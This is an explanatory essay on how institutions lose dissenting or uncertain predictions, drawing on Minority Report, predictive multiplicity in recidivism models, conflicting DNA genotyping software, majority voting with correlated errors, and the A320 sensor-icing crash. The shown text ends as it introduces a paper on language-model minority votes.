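# How institutions treat disagreement and doubt in their predictive systems

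## What it means to suppress a dissenting prediction

A predictive system estimates something that nobody yet knows, such as whether a defendant will commit another offence or whether a component will fail in flight. Institutions often put several models or experts on the same question, and the answers often conflict, but the institution still has to act on one of them. A *dissenting output* is a prediction by one model or expert that conflicts with the prediction the institution adopts. *Suppression* means removing, deliberately or by accident, a dissenting output, a low-confidence output, or the confidence attached to either, before the person who decides can weigh it.

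### Dick's story and Spielberg's film

Philip K. Dick's science-fiction story *The Minority Report* (1956) describes a police agency called Precrime that arrests people for crimes they have not yet committed. Its forecasters are three mutants, the "precogs" Donna, Jerry and Mike, who sit strapped into chairs and babble. Machines turn the babble into punched cards that name future offenders, whom the police send to a detention camp. John Anderton, the agency's founder and head, claims that it has cut felonies by 99.8 per cent. Army headquarters receives a duplicate of every card, so the police cannot secretly discard one.

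The precogs seldom agree completely. A radio announcer explains the rule for handling disagreement by comparing them to computers. If two computers give different answers, nobody can know in advance which is right, so engineers add a third and accept the answer that two of them share, because two machines are unlikely to make the same mistake. Precrime adopts a "majority report" in the same way. The dissenting report usually differs only in a detail of time or place.

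Then a card comes up predicting that Anderton himself will, within a week, murder Leopold Kaplan, a retired general he has never heard of. Anderton goes into hiding, hears the broadcast, and slips back into the building to look for the outvoted report. He finds that it was Jerry's and is still on a reel of rejected data. Jerry had foreseen that Anderton would learn of the prediction and therefore give up the murder, so his report contradicted the accusation itself as well as the details of time and place.

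Anderton's wife Lisa, also a Precrime official, is the first to suggest that everyone in the camps might have reacted as he did if the police had told them the truth. Anderton answers that telling them would have been too risky. A few minutes later, they have switched positions. Lisa points a pistol at him and argues that he must go to the camp, innocent or not, because his tape would discredit Precrime. He replies that a system that can survive only by imprisoning innocent people deserves to be destroyed.

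Anderton soon changes his mind. Kaplan gets hold of the precogs' reports and plans to read Jerry's aloud at an Army rally, so that the Senate will disband Precrime and the Army can recover its old power. Anderton decides to make the published prediction come true. When a colleague asks whether Jerry's report is mistaken, Anderton says it is "absolutely correct" and that he will kill Kaplan anyway. He shoots Kaplan in front of the crowd and goes into exile on another planet.

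Anderton explains only at the end that there had never been a majority. The precogs had reported in sequence, each taking the earlier reports into account. Donna, the first, foresaw that Anderton would discover Kaplan's plot and kill him. Jerry's data included her report, so he foresaw that Anderton would read it and decide against killing Kaplan, wanting only to keep his job and his freedom. Mike, the last, foresaw that Anderton would also learn of Jerry's report, work out what Kaplan meant to do with it, and decide to kill him after all. Donna and Mike both predicted Kaplan's death but agreed on almost nothing that led up to it. Precrime still counted their reports as two votes for the same prediction, which Anderton calls the "illusion of a majority report".

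The announcer's argument for trusting two computers out of three when they agree assumes that the computers work separately and on the same problem. But the precogs Jerry and Mike both built on earlier reports, and each of the three precogs was in effect answering a different question about what Anderton would do, given what he knew by then.

Anderton insists that this can happen only to a police commissioner, since nobody else sees the cards. That is less reassuring than he suggests, because if reading a prediction can change a person's mind, Lisa may have been right about the camps. A warning, which nobody in the story tries, might have prevented crimes as well as arrests did.

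Steven Spielberg's 2002 film keeps the three forecasters but changes what happens to the dissenting prediction. In the story, staff can open the archive of minority tapes. In the film, a scientist, Dr Iris Hineman, tells Anderton that minority reports "are destroyed the instant they occur", according to dialogue reproduced on the TV Tropes page *Minority Report*. Anderton leads the unit but had not known that they existed, and he turns out to have none of his own. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in its entry *Minority Report*, cites his lack of one when it argues that the film reverses the moral of the original. Dick's hero commits murder to save Precrime, whereas in the film its director, Lamar Burgess, murders for it and the agency closes. In the closing scene, transcribed in Dirks's *Greatest Film Scenes and Moments*, Burgess faces much the same choice as Anderton does in the 1956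 story. He can kill Anderton and prove the forecasters right, or spare him and end the programme, and he spares Anderton by shooting himself.

The film also contains a less obvious deletion. Burgess had murdered a woman by copying, down to the clothes, an attempt on her life that the police had just prevented. The precogs foresaw both attacks. A technician, meaning no harm, mistook the second vision for an "echo" of the first and erased it, as technicians routinely did with echoes. Burgess only had to know this routine to hide the murder.

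### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of doubt

Real systems produce a *prediction*, a claim about an outcome that is still unknown, usually in the form of a *score*, such as a 64% chance of arrest within two years. Officials need a yes or a no, so somebody sets a *threshold*, such as counting anyone above 50% as high risk. A threshold discards information by design. Scores of 51% and 99% get the same label, while 49% and 51% get opposite ones. An *ensemble* is several models, or several runs of one model, applied to the same question, and an *aggregation rule* is the formula that combines their answers into one. Precrime uses a majority vote, and the other common choice is an average.

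Scores are useful only if they match results, a property called *calibration*. When a calibrated system makes claims at 70% confidence, 70% of them prove true. Calibration describes many predictions taken together and guarantees little about any one of them. If 30% of released defendants reoffend, a model that assigns 30% to every defendant is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. Two well-calibrated models can also give the same person very different scores, which is one form of predictive multiplicity.

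Study cannot remove doubt that comes from chance in the world (*aleatory* doubt), but evidence can reduce doubt that comes from limited knowledge (*epistemic* doubt). Two urns that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 illustrate the difference. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black. The other also holds 100 red and black balls, but the player does not know how many there are of each. Before the first draw, 50% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of red for either urn. Suppose the player then draws 20 balls from each urn, putting every ball back before the next draw, and 15 of the 20 from each urn are red. The estimate stays at 50% for the known urn but rises to about 73% for the unknown one, if every mixture was equally likely at the start.

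A prediction of "50%" can mean that the outcome is largely down to chance or that the evidence is thin. An official who sees only the number can't tell which, and so doesn't know whether further inquiry would help or waste time. Disagreement between models is often a clue. Models with plenty of good evidence about a case would tend to give similar predictions, so a wide spread suggests that more could still be learned about the case.

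A low-confidence output is easy to confuse with a dissenting one. Suppose three models estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, with the threshold at 50%.

| Defendant | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 51% | 52% | 53% | 52% | High risk |
| Baker | 90% | 88% | 15% | 64% | High risk |
| Clark | 56% | 55% | 47% | 53% | High risk |

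The vote gives Adams, Baker and Clark the same label. For Adams, all three models agree, but each prediction is close to 50%. For Baker, one model dissents confidently, predicting a 15% chance of missing the date and so an 85% chance of turning up. For Clark, Model C dissents, but with low confidence.

The average does not preserve the distinction. It makes Baker look like the clearest case of the three, with a figure far from every model's prediction. The sensible next step also differs. For Baker, somebody should find out whether Model C detected something the others missed or made a mistake. There is no disagreement to investigate for Adams, and it may be that nobody knows the answer.

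### Four ways an output disappears

The aggregation rule can *merge* an output with others, as when it averages a prediction of 15% with two higher ones to produce 64%. Precrime's vote removed Jerry's report from its decision in this way, but Anderton could recover the report because the agency kept its rejected reels. If a system stores only the average, no one can recover the individual predictions from it.

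A display can show a prediction without its confidence level. The clerk sees "high risk" beside Adams's name but no number, though the number is stored in a database. Anderton's card named the killer and the victim but, as far as Dick describes it, didn't show that the precogs had split two to one. Although Anderton had invented the system, he didn't think of the third report until he heard a radio broadcast.

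Sometimes the dissent reaches a person, who then leaves it out of a summary. Lisa defends Ed Witwer, the acting commissioner, on roughly these grounds. Witwer had the original tapes from the start and could have destroyed them at any time. He was working from the majority report on his desk, and she is certain he did not know what Jerry's tape contained.

Finally, someone who knows of an output can *withhold* it from the people who would act on it, or destroy it, as the film's Precrime does with its minority reports. Anderton himself is drawn to a version of this. He regrets that Witwer publicised the majority report, because the police could otherwise have withdrawn it quietly without anyone outside knowing of the error. Once the report was public, the agency's reputation depended on it, so the dissent became far more dangerous to the agency.

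Withholding is the only form of suppression that requires someone to know what they are hiding, and they may have a respectable motive, such as a duty of confidentiality. The other forms can occur even when everyone involved is honest, and several may affect the same output as it passes up the institution.

### Uncertainty absorption

In *Organizations* (1958), the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon use the term *uncertainty absorption* for how this happens. Someone close to the evidence draws a conclusion from it, then passes on the conclusion without the evidence or the doubt.

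In an imaginary hierarchy, an analyst runs the models on Baker's case and writes, "Two of three models put Baker at high risk, average 64%. Model C strongly disagrees." Her supervisor enters "Baker, high risk, 64%" on a weekly sheet. The director receives a list headed "High risk", with Adams, Baker and Clark in alphabetical order. Nobody has lied, and each entry is a fair summary of the one below it. But the director can't ask about Model C because she doesn't know it disagreed. She can judge only whether the supervisor is generally reliable. Much of the decision has moved down to whoever wrote the first summary, probably without that person noticing.

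Limited attention explains much of why competent people suppress dissenting predictions. March and Simon's *Organizations* is about boundedly rational people, who can take in and work through only part of what bears on a choice. *The Challenges of March and Simon's Organizations* (2019), the introduction to a journal issue on the book, credits it with a pioneering role in the study of how such people think. A director with 400 cases a week, for example, will not read 1,200 model outputs, and she employs staff so that she does not have to.

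Organisations also need to act, and doubt makes that harder. *Information Richness*, a paper on management and the design of organisations, describes managers who face unclear events outside the organisation and conflicting departments within it, and holds that organisations "must create an acceptable level of order and certainty". The level of certainty an office finds acceptable for its daily work may be much higher than the evidence supports. Paperwork can add to this problem, since a form with a box for the risk level but none for disagreement leaves the disagreement unrecorded.

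Even a score such as 64% leaves out the reasons behind it. In *A Framework for Heuristic Reasoning About Uncertainty*, Cohen and Grinberg proposed that reasoning programs instead keep "endorsements", explicit records of the reasons for believing or disbelieving a hypothesis. They compared this to a bureaucracy, where a piece of work moves to the next stage only once an official has endorsed it. The analogy is slightly misleading, because an official's signature certifies that the work met the requirements of that stage but doesn't tell the next official what doubts the signer had. The proposed endorsements would also record the reasons against a hypothesis.

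### Suppression and selection

Selecting which predictions to pass on cannot be wrong in itself. An institution that forwarded every output of every model would overwhelm the people it was trying to inform, and engineers are right to ignore a sensor they know to be broken. A definition of suppression therefore has to distinguish it from reasonable selection.

To decide whether a dissenting prediction was suppressed, it seems more useful to ask whether someone able to judge it had a chance to weigh it before it was gone, and whether the institution dropped it because it was a poor prediction or because it was unwelcome, than to look at intent or later accuracy. Intent is a poor test because the film's technician was acting in good faith when he erased the evidence of a murder. Later accuracy is not much better. Kaplan did die, as the majority report had predicted, but he died because Anderton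 wanted to stop Jerry's report from discrediting Precrime. The voting rule had set that report aside before anyone checked whether it bore on the case. Outsiders will find it hard to establish whether anyone weighed a dissent or why the institution dropped it, because the record they need is often the one that disappeared.

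## Why equally accurate models disagree about the same person

A developer predicting reoffending has to choose which records to use, how to clean them, what kind of model to fit and what to optimise. Different reasonable choices produce different models. Often many of these models are about equally accurate but make different predictions for the same defendant. This is called *predictive multiplicity*.

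### From explanations to predictions

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how different models can fit the same data equally well. He called this the "Rashomon effect", after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give believable but incompatible accounts of one crime. Breiman was worried about explanations. If one model fits the data by relying on age and another fits equally well by relying on previous convictions, neither is enough to establish what causes reoffending.

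*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) shifted the focus from explanations to predictions. Two models can rely on different facts and still label every defendant the same way, so choosing between them changes nobody's result. Marx and his co-authors set out to count the people whose label depends on which model is chosen.

The measures start from a *baseline* model, usually the one with the lowest error rate, and a tolerance, such as one percentage point. The *near-best set* contains every model of the same type whose error rate exceeds the baseline's by no more than the tolerance. The tolerance is there because a model that does slightly worse on past records may do better on new people.

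*Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one near-best model contradicts the baseline, so it includes everyone whose prediction depends on the choice of model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose predictions could change if the office replaced its baseline with a single other near-best model.

A defendant will care more about how much models disagree over her own case than about how much they disagree across a whole dataset. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose an *individual conflict ratio*, which measures how much comparably accurate models conflict over one person. They suggest it as a way to meet the Act's accuracy rules, and describe it as similar to self-consistency, an older measure of the chance that two models picked at random agree about that person.

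### Ten people and three models

Suppose an office has records of ten released prisoners and uses three models to predict which of them reoffended. Each model is wrong about two people, and no two models are wrong about the same person.

| Person | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 and 4 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 5 and 6 | Right | Right | Wrong |
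| 7 to 10 | Right | Right | Right |

Models A, B and C are all 80% accurate. Model A is the baseline. Model B contradicts it about persons 1 to 4, and Model C contradicts it about persons 1, 2, 5 and 6. Each contradicts it about four of the ten people, so the discrepancy is 40%. At least one of them contradicts it about each of persons 1 to 6, so the ambiguity is 60%. Of the three possible pairs of models, only B and C agree about person 1, while all three pairs agree about person 7.

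On a yes-or-no question, two models conflict only when exactly one of them is wrong, so their conflicts cannot outnumber their combined mistakes. Two models that make four mistakes in total can therefore conflict on at most four people. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy, the largest share of people on whom a competing model can contradict the baseline model, is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance, which is the extra error the competing model is allowed. Models therefore have more room to disagree when the outcome is hard to predict.

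Ambiguity can be much higher, because each extra model may differ from the baseline on different people. The same paper gives an example with 100 data points and four models, each wrong about a different 25. Any two models conflict on 50 points, and all 100 predictions depend on which model the developer picks. No other model of that type is more accurate, so the developer can't use accuracy to choose among the four.

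But equally accurate models don't have to disagree. If Models A, B and C were all wrong about persons 1 and 2 and right about the rest, they would still be 80% accurate, and both measures would be zero. How much the models disagree depends on how many of their mistakes are about the same people.

Suppose the office deploys Model A, perhaps only because its developer finished it first. Persons 1 and 2 get wrong predictions, though both rejected models would have been right about them. Nobody at the office will notice the conflict, because nobody runs Models B and C on incoming cases. Unlike Precrime, the office therefore has no rejected reports to search. Whoever chose Model A was probably comparing accuracy figures without thinking about any particular prisoner.

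There can be more models with near-best accuracy than anyone could run, so a developer can fairly deny suppressing disagreement from models nobody built. That defence is much weaker if the developer compared three final models and still has the two it didn't choose, because running them on each new case would usually take little computing.

### How much disagreement real records allow

Marx and colleagues applied their measures to eight American datasets on rearrest and on defendants who fail to appear in court. One came from the records that the news organisation ProPublica used in 2016 to examine COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. The researchers fitted their own linear models to predict rearrest for any crime and did not test COMPAS itself. Their models add up points for facts such as age and previous convictions.

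The best of these models was wrong about 33% of people. Another model, only one percentage point less accurate, gave the opposite prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within one percentage point of the best disagreed with its prediction. This share, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. In the records on violent crime, near-best models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people, so the choice of model mattered about twice as often for African-Americans.

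For each person, the researchers used an optimising program to find the most accurate model that would give that person the opposite answer, then checked whether its error rate was within the tolerance. They also trained 1,100 models by a standard method with varied settings. This needed less computation, but it found an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%, and a discrepancy of 7% instead of 17%. A developer who retrains a model a few times may therefore find some conflicts, but can't rule them out if none appear.

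Counting only yes-or-no conflicts treats small and large differences in scores alike. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts the measures to risk scores by counting a person only if some near-best model changes their score by at least a chosen amount. Suppose Models A and C in the earlier example of missed court dates are equally accurate. Switching from A to C lowers Baker's score by 75 points and Clark's by 9. Both scores cross the threshold, so a yes-or-no count includes both people, but a count with a 20-point minimum includes only Baker.

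The same paper points out that if a system refused to predict whenever a near-best model disagreed, its refusal rate would equal the ambiguity. On the ProPublica records, it would have refused in 44% of cases. Few courts have the staff to decide that many cases themselves, which gives an institution a practical motive not to measure ambiguity.

### Reoffending in Catalonia

A more recent study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), found far less conflict. It examined RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi combines 43 facts about a prisoner to rate their risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Prison staff use this rating in evaluations that inform parole decisions.

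Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 prison releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted as a reoffender anyone who returned to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release, and 39% did. They trained new models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended.

The new models were simple scoring sheets with whole-number weights, built so that a worse answer on any item could never lower the risk score. In each of ten runs, the researchers fitted an accurate model, then searched for others within one percentage point of its accuracy whose error rates differed as little as possible between age, sex and nationality groups. This gave them a pool of 78 models.

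Two models drawn at random from the pool of 78 agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. But the models' weights varied a lot, so they weren't near-copies of one another.

The models disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the decision threshold, and almost never about people whose scores were further away. Most of the contested prisoners therefore seem to resemble Clark more than Baker.

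The study's results can sound alarming or reassuring depending on which figure an institution quotes. Two randomly chosen models conflicted only 9% of the time, but for roughly 30% of people, at least one of the 78 models disagreed with the others. Adding models can raise the 30% figure but not lower it, because one conflicting prediction is enough to count a person as contested, while the 9% figure could move either way.

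Singh and Castillo also worked out the least agreement that a pool of models could possibly show. If *r* out of *K* models are wrong about a person, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total is largest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. Let *μ* be the average number of models wrong about a person and *d* the part of *μ* after the decimal point. Average agreement then cannot fall below

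1 − [*μ*(*K* − *μ*) − *d*(1 − *d*)] ÷ [*K*(*K* − 1)/2].

In the example of ten people and three models, *μ* is 0.6 and the minimum agreement is 60%, which is exactly how often those models agree. For 78 models that were each wrong about 35% of people, close to the test error of the models the Catalan search started from, the minimum would be about 54%. The observed agreement was much higher, at 91%, because the real models largely made the same mistakes. The minimum is correct as a limit, but it assumes that the models' mistakes overlap as little as possible, which is unlikely when they are trained on the same records for the same purpose.

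The 91% also needs some caution, because the requirements on weights and group error rates excluded many models that the earlier American study would have counted, and all the data come from one prison system. The 78 models are only those that one search found, and Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they have not established whether another acceptable model would reverse a given person's prediction. Their result is good evidence about the models a careful developer is likely to produce, but much weaker evidence that any one prisoner's label would stay the same under every acceptable model.

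One proposal for contested cases is to give each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 models, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. A prisoner is then labelled a likely reoffender only if all the models give that result. On the 2019 releases, this policy wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for the starting models. It also missed 31% of those who did, compared with 17% for the starting models and 84% for the RisCanvi model in use. Balanced accuracy, which gives reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal weight, hardly changed, at 70.6% compared with 70.0% for the starting models. The policy mostly reduces false alarms by missing more reoffenders, and whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is.

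### Two programs and one DNA sample

Different programs can give different answers about whose DNA is on an object, even though that question is about the past and has a definite answer. Disagreement about reoffending may seem less surprising, since the future is hard to predict.

The difficult samples are small and contain DNA from more than one person. Laboratory equipment turns a sample into a chart of peaks, which mark genetic variants at particular places in the genome, called loci. A faint peak may be a trace of somebody's DNA or just noise. *Probabilistic genotyping* programs work out which combinations of people could plausibly have produced the chart. As *When algorithms testify* explains, the result is a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the chart would be if the suspect had contributed DNA with how probable it would be if someone else had. A ratio above 1 counts towards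 including the suspect, and one below 1 counts towards excluding him. The two most widely used programs are STRmix, from New Zealand, and TrueAllele, made by Cybergenetics in Pittsburgh.

TrueAllele and STRmix analysed the same DNA profile in the New York murder prosecution of Nick Hillary in 2016. TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. STRmix's result depended on the threshold below which the analyst discards peaks. According to Cybergenetics, which sells TrueAllele in competition with STRmix, STRmix included Hillary as a contributor at a threshold of 50 relative fluorescent units but excluded him at 30, because the lower threshold kept faint peaks that may have pointed away from him. The court acquitted him. Cybergenetics helped the defence without charge and takes some credit for the verdict, but an acquittal doesn't establish which DNA result was correct. The company also warns that an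 expert could select data to suit whichever side is paying.

In a federal drug case in California, the defendant asked for DNA tests on two drug packages. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) compares the results from two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, for the same item. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the defendant *not* having contributed DNA. TrueAllele gave a ratio of between 1.2 million and 16.7 million in favour of the defendant having contributed, depending on the reference population.

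Both programs' results supported exclusion, but the difference in their strength can still matter a great deal. Suppose other evidence had put the odds that the man's DNA was on the package at ten to one in favour. A ratio of 24 would then give a 71% chance that his DNA was not on the package, while a ratio of 1.2 million would give a chance of more than 99.99%.

No court had to choose between them. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) report in *Commentary on*, a published reply to Thompson, that the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence and offered a plea agreement, which the court accepted in March 2023. Perlin works for Cybergenetics and developed TrueAllele.

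Thompson examined the results locus by locus and attributed the gap to small differences in modelling methods, thresholds and estimated mixture proportions, and to what he called an ad hoc procedure TrueAllele uses to assign ratios at some loci. In his view, the analysis rests on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

Perlin and colleagues give a simpler explanation, which is that the programs received different amounts of data. TrueAllele applies no threshold and used 210 peaks at 21 loci. With a threshold of 40 rfu, STRmix had 24 peaks at 14 loci, too few, they argue, for an informative analysis of two people's DNA. They reran STRmix with other thresholds:

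| Threshold | Peaks used | STRmix ratio in favour of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 90 rfu | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 rfu (as reported) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 rfu | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 rfu | 54 | 4.8 million |

This is strong evidence that the threshold accounts for most of the gap, since STRmix at 10 rfu came close to TrueAllele's lowest figure. It is weaker evidence for their claim that more data yields more information, because the strongest result came from 38 peaks rather than 54. It also doesn't really refute Thompson, since where to set the threshold, or whether to have one, is itself a modelling choice, and here that choice changed the result by a factor of millions.

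The dispute is also partisan. Cybergenetics' *Response to Thompson article in the Journal of Forensic Sciences* (2023) alleges that the prosecutor hired Thompson to block the TrueAllele result, and it rejects the premise that the two programs should have given the same ratio. The STRmix developer John Buckleton also signed a separate reply, *Commentary On* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2024), which raises its own objections. It discusses whether analysts should vary the threshold in casework and what to do with several ratios for one item. It also questions how the evidence was stored and handled. Problems there would limit what could be concluded about who had done what, even if it were firmly established whose DNA it was.

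Gaps this large are probably unusual. A 2026 review, *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, notes that STRmix and a third program, EuroForMix, generally came within a factor of ten of each other on mixtures. Perlin and his co-authors accept that TrueAllele and STRmix often agree when DNA is plentiful. The two programs diverge on faint samples, where the results depend more on their assumptions.

### Finding out which model is right

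A conflict between two models shows that the answer depends on how they were built or configured. Neither the conflict nor a plea agreement can show which model is better, because that requires cases where the truth is already known. Thompson wants laboratories to test the programs on samples from known people that closely resemble the disputed evidence. Perlin and colleagues reply that eight peer-reviewed studies have validated TrueAllele on mixtures of two to ten people. For the California case, the important question is whether any of those test samples were as faint as the one on the package.

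Past outcomes can help resolve disagreements between models that make predictions about people. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) take the two models that disagree most and gather past cases, kept out of training, where one model's predictions are all higher than the other's. They use the recorded outcomes to find which model did worse on those cases. They then move that model's predictions partly towards the outcomes and partly towards the average of all the models, and repeat this with other pairs. In their experiments, this often brought disagreement close to zero while accuracy stayed competitive. The procedure can show that a model does badly on a group of similar people, but not that it is wrong about a particular person in the group.

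Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) warn in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that models can agree and all be wrong, so a system that calls in a human expert only when its models conflict will miss those errors. In the Catalan data, for example, the lowest-risk policy flags a prisoner only if all 78 models predict reoffending, yet it still flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend.

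## How voting and averaging remove a minority answer

When several models or experts answer the same question, an institution usually counts their votes or averages their forecasts. Both methods tend to be more accurate than a typical member of the group, but they can discard a correct answer that only a minority gave. How often this happens depends mostly on whether the members make the same mistakes.

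### Condorcet's arithmetic

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such voters, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with enough voters the figure approaches 100%.

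Majority voting lowers accuracy when the voters are usually wrong. Three independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

Even when Condorcet's conditions hold, the dissenter is often right. Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time split two to one on 63% of questions, and in 30% of those splits the lone voter is right. More generally, if each voter is right with probability *p*, the dissenter is right in 1 − *p* of the splits. An institution that finds a correct answer among its outvoted ones therefore can't conclude from that alone that its voting rule is faulty.

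Majority voting assumes that models make errors independently, which is usually false. If three models answer the same ten yes-or-no questions and each gets three wrong, the majority's score depends on which questions each one misses.

| Where the mistakes fall | Majority right | Two-to-one splits | Splits where the minority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two models are wrong on the same question | 10 of 10 | 9 | 0 |
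| All three are wrong on the same three questions | 7 of 10 | 0 | – |
| Two models are wrong together on four questions, and one is wrong alone on a fifth | 6 of 10 | 5 | 4 |

When two models at a time make the same mistakes, the vote does worse than any single model, and an office that chose the minority answer in every split would have scored 9 out of 10. When all three models share every mistake, the models never disagree, so the office gets no warning.

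### How many independent votes a panel contains

Statisticians can express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of independent votes. Let *r* be the correlation between any two voters, where 0 means that their votes are unrelated and 1 means that they always match. If each vote has variance *σ*², the average of *n* votes has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. An average of *m* fully independent votes has variance *σ*² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives

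*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0, the panel is equivalent to *n* independent voters, and if *r* is 1, it is equivalent to one. Adding members helps less and less because *m* can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent voters.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) applied the formula to people who predict the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page at random and counts which version leads more of them to buy or sign up. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience running such tests picked the winner of each of 50 past tests. The original page had won half of them and the new version the other half.

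The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance. A majority vote of all 15 did no better, getting 24 of the 50 right. They agreed with one another far more than they agreed with the results. The correlation between their answers was 0.54, so the 15 practitioners counted as 15 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8 independent votes. A thousand practitioners with the same correlation would count as about 1.85.

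Panels of language models did little better. Dooskin had Google's Gemini models cast 16 votes on each test, and by the same formula those 16 were worth between 1.9 and 2.6 votes. Using a larger model made little difference. On the 34 tests where both models' panels were unanimous, the two panels always chose the same page.

Unanimity was also a poor guide to accuracy. In a later trial, 25 of a panel's 33 unanimous verdicts were right, but choosing the new version every time would have been right 31 times. An earlier run had covered 31 of those 33 tests and reached the same verdict on each, so rerunning the panel would not have exposed its mistakes on them.

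The formula can mislead when voters are accurate, because they agree partly by being right. The correlation between their answers then overstates how redundant they are, so the correlation between their mistakes is the better measure. This matters little for the 15 practitioners, who agreed strongly but scored at chance on a balanced set of tests. Dooskin suggests that they shared the same professional folklore about what makes a good page.

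Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells predictions of this kind and has an interest in showing that human experts do badly. He labels the result "exploratory", and all the tests came from one agency's collection. The figure of 1.8 is a believable estimate for this panel on this task, but applying it to expert panels in general would be a mistake.

### Two frozen sensors

Aircraft designers also use voting among sensors, and a fatal accident in 2008 shows what can happen when two of the sensors fail for the same reason. These sensors measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

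The avionics engineer Peter Lemme explains the case for three sensors in satcom.guru's *737 AoA and redundancy* (2019). A computer with two sensors can detect a disagreement and switch off whatever depends on them, but a third sensor lets it discount the outlier and keep the system working. The radio announcer in Dick's story gives the same reason for adding a third computer.

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany pilots took off from Perpignan in southern France, as flight 888T, to check the systems of a leased Airbus A320 before the airline returned it to Air New Zealand. *Information Sheet I*, a summary by France's air-accident investigator, the BEA, reports that angle sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed fixed for the rest of the flight.

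In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011), two of the bureau's investigators, trace the fault to a wash three days earlier, when workers rinsed dust off the newly painted fuselage without covering the sensors. Water got into two of the sensors and froze during the flight, and both stuck at what the investigators call "identical values" while the third still worked.

An A320's computers normally stop a pilot from raising the nose to a dangerous angle. At about 4,000 feet, the crew improvised a test of this protection by reducing thrust and letting the aircraft slow down. The computers did not intervene, because matching readings from the two blocked sensors had disabled the protection. Lemme cites the accident as a case of two failed sensors outvoting the good one.

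A stall warning sounded close to the angle at which the wing would actually stall, which David and Sartorius take as evidence that the third sensor was working. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose. But the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up, and a change in the control system kept it from moving back automatically. The extra thrust and speed pitched the nose up to more than 50 degrees, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

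The correct reading therefore reached the pilots only as an alarm when the plane was close to stalling. According to a Flight Safety Foundation summary of the BEA's final report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), the crew did not know that ice had blocked the sensors. A message that one sensor disagreed with the other two might have led them to call off the test.

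The voting rule was only one of several causes. David and Sartorius also blame the careless rinse, the improvised programme of checks and the pilots' lack of training for such a flight. They list four safety recommendations, none of which concerns how the computers compare sensors.

The vote failed again in 2014, when two of the three angle sensors on an Airbus A321 jammed near Pamplona, Spain, and the computers responded to the false readings by pushing the nose down. They ignored the third sensor, which was correct, because their program treated two similar values as the true ones, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411*. The pilots recovered by switching off one of the units that processed the sensor data. As *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes, the computers had already rejected the unit connected to the good sensor, so losing a second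 unit turned off the protection that was pushing the nose down, and the aircraft landed safely.

One remedy is to check each sensor separately for signs of failure before any vote. Lemme, writing about the two-sensor Boeing 737, proposes checks for a large constant error and for a reading that changes implausibly fast. Both checks could miss a sensor frozen at a believable angle, though a check that the reading had moved at all might catch it. A rule on the US Department of Transportation website takes a similar approach for some Airbus aircraft, requiring flight computers that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

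### Overturning a majority of language models

Engineers can test a sensor for a specific fault such as ice, but it is harder to know what to look for when one language model disagrees with two others. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tried to learn from the way models argue.

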